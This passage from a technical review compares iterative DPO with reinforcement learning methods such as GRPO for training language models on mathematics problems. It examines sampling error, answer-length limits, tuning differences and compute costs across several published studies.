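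Only RL-GT's leads over the two DPO schemes on Llama exceed the usual threshold of about two standard errors. This test is cautious, because all the models answered the same questions, and a hard question tends to be hard for all of them. If exactly one of two models is right on a share $d$ of the questions, the standard error of a small gap is about $\sqrt{d/500}$, or 2.0 points when $d$ is 20%. I-RPO's fall below the untrained model would then exceed the threshold too, but SeRL's lead over RL-GT and both Qwen gaps still wouldn't. The 3.0-point fall after supervised training on Llama's own correct answers, which seemed to support the overfitting explanation for I-RPO, is also below the threshold.

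The other tests strengthen the case on Llama. RL-GT led I-RPO's last round by 17.7 points on TabMWP, far more than sampling error could explain. On ASDiv, which has 2,305 elementary problems, SR-DPO's score fell from 84.6% to 57.5%, and the final score has a standard error of about one point. Such a large drop on easy problems suggests that the model's output had broken down.

On Qwen, RL-GT also finished ahead of I-RPO on all five tests, which makes sampling error a less likely explanation than it would be if MATH-500 were the only test. But all five comparisons use the same two trained models, and each scheme was trained with only one random seed. Another seed could have produced a different ranking.

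Some of the published scores don't fit the stated procedure. Each MATH-500 problem is worth 0.2 points, so one greedy run can't produce a score with an odd last digit. RL-GT's 49.7% on Llama would mean 248.5 correct answers. Five of the eleven Llama scores in the main results have this problem, while none of the Qwen scores do. Averaging several runs would explain these scores and reduce the noise from individual runs, but the uncertainty from having only 500 questions would remain.

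Comparing SeRL's best round with RL-GT's only score also favours SeRL. The highest of three independent scores with the same true value is, on average, 0.85 standard errors too high, or 1.9 points here. The actual bias is smaller because the rounds share their test questions. SeRL's later rounds stayed at 52.0% or above on Llama, so its third-round score was probably not high by chance.

The limit on answer length could also have affected the results. SeRL limited answers to 1,024 tokens in training and on the medical tests. If the mathematics tests had the same limit, a longer correct solution would have been marked wrong. RL-GT and I-RPO discouraged unfinished solutions in training by giving no credit to answers without a correct final result, while SR-DPO's rubric gave points for incomplete ones. Longer solutions might therefore explain some of SR-DPO's decline, but the study doesn't report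 how long each scheme's answers were.

### The audit in one table

| Condition | Which scheme it favours | Could it explain RL-GT's lead over the DPO schemes? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | RL-GT and I-RPO equally, over SR-DPO | Not over I-RPO; probably little over SR-DPO, since RL-MV needed no labels |
| Filtering of problems | SeRL | No, because RL-GT had no filter |
| Answers per problem | RL-GT, if it sampled 16 | Part of it, but not I-RPO's loss on Llama |
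| Refreshes | RL-GT | Part of it, but probably not I-RPO's loss on Llama |
| Passes | I-RPO and SR-DPO, on paper | No; the third round widened the gap on Llama only because I-RPO got worse |
| Tuning and checkpoint selection | Probably RL-GT and SeRL | Yes, possibly including I-RPO's loss on Llama |
| Judge training | Every scheme except SR-DPO | Much of SR-DPO's collapse on Llama |
| Sampling error | None in particular | Possibly on Qwen; not on Llama |

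## Other comparisons on shared problems and what skews them

Several other studies have compared DPO with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers. One reports a tie, one a clear win for reinforcement learning and one a clear win for DPO. Much of the disagreement comes from small test sets, separate software and limits on answer length.

### A tie that depends on 70 problems

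DPO-VP (Tu et al., 2025) applies iterative DPO to pairs scored against reference answers. After six rounds on 8,000 MATH problems, a Qwen model averaged 48.2% on five benchmarks. Reinforcement learning models from other teams averaged between 46.9% and 48.7% and took far more hardware to train.

Two of the five benchmarks, AMC23 and AIME 2024, have only 40 and 30 problems. Each counts for a fifth of the average, the same as MATH-500 with its 500 problems, and the ranking changes when both are left out.

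| Average over | DPO-VP (%) | Reinforcement learning models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 48.2 | 46.9 to 48.7 |
| The three larger benchmarks | 49.0 | 49.2 to 53.0 |

One extra correct answer on AIME 2024 adds 3.3 points to that score and 0.67 points to the five-benchmark average. Three extra correct answers add 2 points to the average, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest averages among the reinforcement learning models. If a model solves about 60% of AMC23 and 25% of AIME 2024, each score has a standard error of about 8 points, and the uncertainty in these two scores alone gives the average a standard error of 2.2 points.

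On the larger benchmarks, DPO-VP was about level with the weakest reinforcement learning model and 4.0 points behind the strongest, which is still a good result for a method that needs less compute. But the other teams had used their own code and settings, so neither result can be attributed to the training loop alone.

The result may not carry over to other models either. Tu and colleagues found that DPO helped strong base models most, and their result on a Llama model was weak. Qwen's mathematics models can improve a lot even when trained on random rewards, so a method that works mainly on them may be drawing out abilities that many other kinds of training would too.

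### A wider gap in separate software

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares iterative DPO with several reinforcement learning algorithms, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The researchers had about 860,000 labelled problems available, so their results are more relevant to the choice of algorithm than to training with scarce data.

The comparison also included RAFT, a form of rejection sampling. The model answers a batch of problems, trains to reproduce its correct answers, and moves on to the next batch. RAFT++ adds clipping and a correction for answers that come from a slightly older model. Reinforce, the simplest reinforcement learning algorithm tested, gives each correct answer a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1, without comparing answers to the same problem.

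| Training | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 23.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 76.0 | 31.2 | 39.3 | 48.8 |
| RAFT | 77.4 | 40.8 | 38.6 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 79.0 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 52.5 |
| Reinforce | 80.1 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 53.9 |
| RAFT++ | 80.2 | 44.9 | 43.3 | 56.1 |
| GRPO | 81.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 56.3 |

(Figures are accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 sampled answers per problem. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad-level problems.)

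GRPO scored an average of 7.5 points higher than iterative DPO across the three benchmarks. Almost two-thirds of that gap comes from Minerva, where GRPO led by 14.3 points. On the other two benchmarks, GRPO beat DPO by an average of 4.1 points, and PPO beat DPO by only 1.4. The choice between reinforcement learning algorithms therefore mattered about as much as the choice between DPO and PPO.

The reinforcement learning algorithms and RAFT ran in one software framework with largely the same settings. Iterative DPO ran in separate code that Zhang and colleagues wrote for their *Online-DPO-R1* project. That code pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, like most of the DPO schemes above, but its prompts, sampling and number of updates may differ from those in the shared framework. Xiong and colleagues write that they tuned every algorithm as fully as they could, which makes a badly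 chosen learning rate less likely but doesn't remove the other differences.

The same team had earlier been more positive about DPO. In the model card *Qwen2.5 7B DPO*, they described their iterative DPO as comparable to PPO from the same starting model, based on five benchmarks that included AMC23 and AIME 2024. They left AIME 2024 out of the later comparison because its results had been very noisy for every algorithm.

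Other experiments by Xiong and colleagues narrow down the possible causes of DPO's deficit. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Reinforce improved most when they removed the problems on which every sampled answer was wrong. Reinforce makes all the sampled answers to such a problem less likely without providing a better one to learn from. GRPO gives these answers an advantage of zero, which in effect filters them out. Xiong and colleagues conclude that this filtering is GRPO's main strength, and that dividing by the standard deviation adds little.

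DPO also filters out prompts with no correct sampled answer, because it needs one to build a pair. If this filtering is GRPO's main strength, DPO already has it, and something else must explain DPO's lower score. Training against wrong answers may have hurt DPO somewhat, since RAFT doesn't do this and scored 3.5 points higher. DPO's less frequent sampling and separate code may also have contributed. In the Llama experiments that varied the refresh rate within one codebase, DPO on fresh answers matched GRPO, so the DPO loss doesn't necessarily cause a large gap.

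### A win for DPO under a tight length limit

In *How Much Online RL is Enough?*, Verma and Ravindran (2026) used GRPO and DPO in one pipeline. They first trained a model with GRPO for a limited number of steps, then used it to generate eight answers to each of 1,500 MATH problems. Every problem with both correct and wrong answers supplied one preference pair. Finally, they went back to the original model and trained it on those pairs with DPO, so the GRPO stage affects the result only through the answers it helps to produce.

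This is a fairly small-data experiment, with about 700 pairs in each version. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPU-hours for Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 45.8 | – |
| DPO, answers from the untrained model | 56.2 | 47.1 | 2.2 |
| DPO, answers after 150 GRPO steps | 62.4 | 46.4 | 3.8 |
| DPO, answers after 500 GRPO steps | 58.5 | 49.4 | 10.4 |
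| DPO, answers after 1,000 GRPO steps | 57.6 | 47.9 | 20.8 |
| GRPO for 1,000 steps, 2 answers per problem | 51.6 | 46.1 | 26.6 |
| GRPO for 1,000 steps, 4 answers per problem | 53.2 | 47.5 | 52.2 |

On Qwen, DPO after a short GRPO stage beat full GRPO by 10.8 points. Even DPO without any GRPO stage was 4.6 points ahead.

But the GRPO run was weak, partly because it sampled only two answers per problem. At most half of such groups can be expected to contain both a correct and a wrong answer, and only if the model solves every problem exactly half the time. Training also cut off answers at 384 tokens, so a sound solution that had not yet reached its final answer got no reward. DPO's pairs came from answers of up to 512 tokens for Qwen and 896 for Llama. Verma and Ravindran themselves suggest that the shorter limit held GRPO back.

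GRPO's learning rate was $10^{-5}$, a fifth of DPO's. The two losses don't need the same rate, but over 1,000 steps GRPO raised the accuracy of the Qwen model's sampled answers to the training problems only from 40.3% to 44.6%. Chaudhry used the same software library with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and eight answers per problem, and GRPO gained 11.5 points on test problems in 300 steps. GRPO can clearly learn much faster than it did here, but Chaudhry's model and task were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that a higher rate would have helped.

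### Was the test itself cutting answers off?

The same untrained Qwen model scored 49.1% on MATH-500 in Verma and Ravindran's study and 74.2% in the SeRL study. Both studies used greedy decoding. The most likely explanation is that Verma and Ravindran's test also cut off long answers, although they don't report a length limit for testing.

The other scores fit this explanation. Qwen's 90.9% on GSM8K is normal for this model, and solutions to grade-school problems are short. Llama's 45.8% on MATH-500 is close to the 47.4% it scored in the refresh-rate experiments. If the tests used the same length limits as the answers for DPO, Llama had 896 tokens per solution and Qwen only 512, so many of Qwen's longer solutions would have been cut off, but few of Llama's. A badly matched prompt could also lower a score, but it would probably have lowered Qwen's GSM8K score too.

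If so, DPO may have improved Qwen's score partly by making its answers shorter. Every chosen answer had reached its final result within 512 tokens, while some rejected ones had been cut off. In an example pair that Verma and Ravindran print, the rejected answer stops before giving a final result. Training on such pairs would teach the model to finish within the limit. Even the best DPO model scored 62.4%, which is 11.8 points below the score that the SeRL study reports for the untrained model.

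If the truncation account is right, GRPO should also have learned to write short answers, since its token limit was tighter. Its small gain is evidence against that account, unless GRPO trained too slowly to learn much. A test with a limit of several thousand tokens would settle whether truncation explains the results.

The Llama results are less affected by this problem, and DPO's lead in them is small. The best DPO run scored 1.9 points higher than GRPO with four answers. But that run was picked as the best of six by its test score, and a score on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the two methods are effectively tied on Llama.

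### Did the short GRPO stage improve the pairs?

Verma and Ravindran attribute the peak at 150 steps to the quality of the pairs. They argue that DPO learns most from problems the model solves about half the time, here three to five times out of eight. The share of usable problems in this range was 33.9% before any GRPO training and 36.3% after 150 steps.

That is a rise from about 240 to about 251 problems, and eleven more problems are unlikely to account for six points of accuracy. Across the six versions, the correlation between this share and test accuracy was 0.37, below the roughly 0.81 needed to pass the usual significance test with six data points. The short GRPO stage may well have helped, for instance by making the answers shorter or better formatted, but there is little evidence that it helped by raising this share.

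They also ruled out the number of pairs as an explanation, because reducing it from 708 to 680 lowered performance by only 0.6 points. That removed just 4% of the data, so it doesn't show what would happen with half as many pairs.

Their advice on getting more pairs from the same labels is more useful to someone who has few labels. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 doubled the share of usable problems from 23.3% to 47.2%, mainly because the model failed every attempt on fewer problems. They report a similar increase, from 26% to 47%, when problems from the hardest of MATH's five levels were replaced with problems from a much easier one.

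The second claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's counts. Levels 3 and 4 supplied 246 usable problems. If 632 level 2 problems replaced the 632 from level 5, those level 2 problems would have had to supply the other 462 usable ones, a yield of 73%. Level 3 yielded only 27%, largely because the model already solved many of those problems every time, and level 2 is easier still. The higher temperature probably explains most of both increases. Dropping problems the model never solves still makes sense, but it shouldn't be expected to double the number of pairs.

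### Learning only from correct answers

Chaudhry used far fewer problems and took more care to make the comparison fair, training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same sets of at most 100 counting problems. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning resembles RAFT, except that the untrained model generates all the answers at the start. It generated 192 per problem, or 19,200 for 100 problems, the same number GRPO sampled over its 300 steps. Chaudhry then trained the model on the correct answers for several passes.

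Chaudhry tuned rejection sampling more than GRPO to avoid favouring GRPO. Rejection sampling was tried in nine configurations on each of the three problem sets, or 27 runs in total, while GRPO used a single recipe taken almost unchanged from earlier work. Chaudhry fixed the main comparisons and the criteria for success before training began. The untrained model scored 67.3% on the 300 test problems.

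| Training problems | Rejection sampling (%) | GRPO (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| 100 mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| 73 with both correct and wrong answers | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |
| The same 73, rejection sampling in three rounds | 70.1 | 77.8 | 7.7 |

Single-round rejection sampling hardly improved on the untrained model. In the last two rows, GRPO also had more answers to learn from (19,200 compared with 14,016), but its lead was similar on the 100-problem sets, where the numbers of answers were equal.

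Answer length could also have biased this comparison. GRPO's answers grew longer, and after training on the mixed set, 8.7% of them were cut off at the 4,352-token limit and counted as wrong, compared with 2.0% for rejection sampling. Chaudhry recalculated the results, counting every cut-off answer from rejection sampling as correct and every one from GRPO as wrong, and GRPO still led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate set of harder problems, 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers were cut off, depending on the run, so those scores can't show which method is better.

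One reason for the gap is that rejection sampling trained the model mostly on problems it could already solve. On the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers used for training came from the hard third, and five problems contributed none. With GRPO, the problems that produce updates change as the model improves. Early in training on the same set, 26% to 29% of GRPO's groups had uniform rewards and gave no signal. By the end, 61% to 70% did, so the remaining updates came from problems the model still sometimes failed. Most of GRPO's gain on the test was on hard problems.

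A simple fix, such as keeping the same number of correct answers for each problem, might help rejection sampling. Chaudhry lists this among the untested options, so the result applies to only one way of training on filtered answers.

### How much of the gap would DPO close?

In the three-round version, each round's answers came from the newly trained model. This version recovered 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. The figure is uncertain because testing the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. The three-round version also made more updates and trained on more answers, so the newer answers may not explain the whole gain.

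Xiong and colleagues found almost no gap between RAFT++ and GRPO. Their method sampled new answers continually and had a huge supply of problems, while Chaudhry's used three sets of answers to 73 problems. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. RAFT++'s answers also lost variety faster than GRPO's, and its progress slowed after about 100 iterations. With few problems, a model's progress may slow sooner.

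None of Chaudhry's runs used DPO, so they are only indirect evidence about it. The 70% of the gap that remained after three rounds reflects several advantages of GRPO, including its 300 refreshes, its higher learning rate and its use of wrong answers. Iterative DPO also learns from wrong answers, which rejection sampling discards. Adding the DPO loss to supervised training on the chosen answers raised Llama 2's GSM8K score by about eight points, and a similar benefit here would close much of the gap.

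The result could also be the opposite, since DPO can lower the probability of correct answers along with wrong ones. The experiment would have been easy to add, because the 19,200 stored answers to the mixed problems included both correct and wrong answers, so a single round of DPO would have needed no more sampling.

### Equal data and equal compute

Two methods trained on the same number of examples don't necessarily get the same data. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used about 1,200 examples for each method, on four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each DPO example was a ready-made pair of answers to a GSM8K problem, while each GRPO example was a problem from the GSM8K training set, to which the model wrote its own answers. All four models received the same DPO pairs, so the pairs can't have reflected each model's own mistakes.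 The study therefore compares offline DPO with online GRPO, and any gap between them would combine the effects of the loss and the source of the answers.

Rao and colleagues (2026) matched sampling budgets more carefully. They limited standard iterative DPO to two or four answers per problem, to match their own method's exploration budget. But their method also trains on preference pairs, so the results don't show how iterative DPO compares with reinforcement learning. None of the studies described here compares the two on the same problems with the same compute.

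### What the saved compute is worth

*Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) names heavy compute use and complicated training systems as the main drawbacks of online methods such as PPO and GRPO. Generating answers uses most of the compute, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished answer all at once during training. DPO saves compute by reusing stored answers.

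Verma and Ravindran's table seems to show a sevenfold saving in GPU time, with 3.8 GPU-hours for the best Qwen run and 26.6 for GRPO, but their abstract gives a figure of about four. The lower figure is more believable, because the GRPO steps in the pipeline somehow ran faster than those in the baseline. The pipeline version with 1,000 GRPO steps took 20.8 hours in all, while 1,000 steps of GRPO alone with the same settings took 26.6. At the baseline's speed, the best run's 150 steps would take 4.0 hours. Adding 2.2 hours for the answers and the DPO training gives 6.2, so GRPO would use 4.3 times as much GPU time.

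Training on stored answers can take more compute than GRPO. On Chaudhry's easy problems, rejection sampling made 6,920 updates over 47.2 million tokens, because the best configuration went through the data many times, while GRPO made 300 updates over 12.4 million tokens. Counting only the sampled answers would make the two runs appear to use the same amount of compute.

Training on few problems costs little. At $2 per GPU-hour, saving 23 hours saves $46, and one expert could easily charge more than that for an hour of writing reference answers. When labels are scarce, a few points of accuracy are usually worth more than the saved compute, and DPO's lower cost matters mainly because it allows more runs to find good settings. The savings can matter more for large models or long answers, where a single run can be expensive.

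### What developers use

Reinforcement learning has become the usual choice for reasoning tasks with checkable answers. *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* describes academic and open-source work in 2025 as relying mainly on online methods. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier models used PPO or DPO mainly to improve instruction following and safety, while more of the compute for newer reasoning models goes to RLVR, long solutions and tool use.

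The wide adoption of GRPO is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is better when data are scarce. Xiong and colleagues observe that many projects adopted it because DeepSeek-R1 had succeeded with it, often without testing the alternatives. Large developers also have more labelled problems and compute than the projects considered here.

Some open recipes use both methods. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, goes through supervised training, then DPO, then RLVR. Its DPO stage isn't iterative preference optimisation, though, because the chosen answers come from a stronger outside model and the rejected answers from a weaker one. Rao and colleagues reversed the order, running their DPO experiments on Llama and Qwen models that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning.
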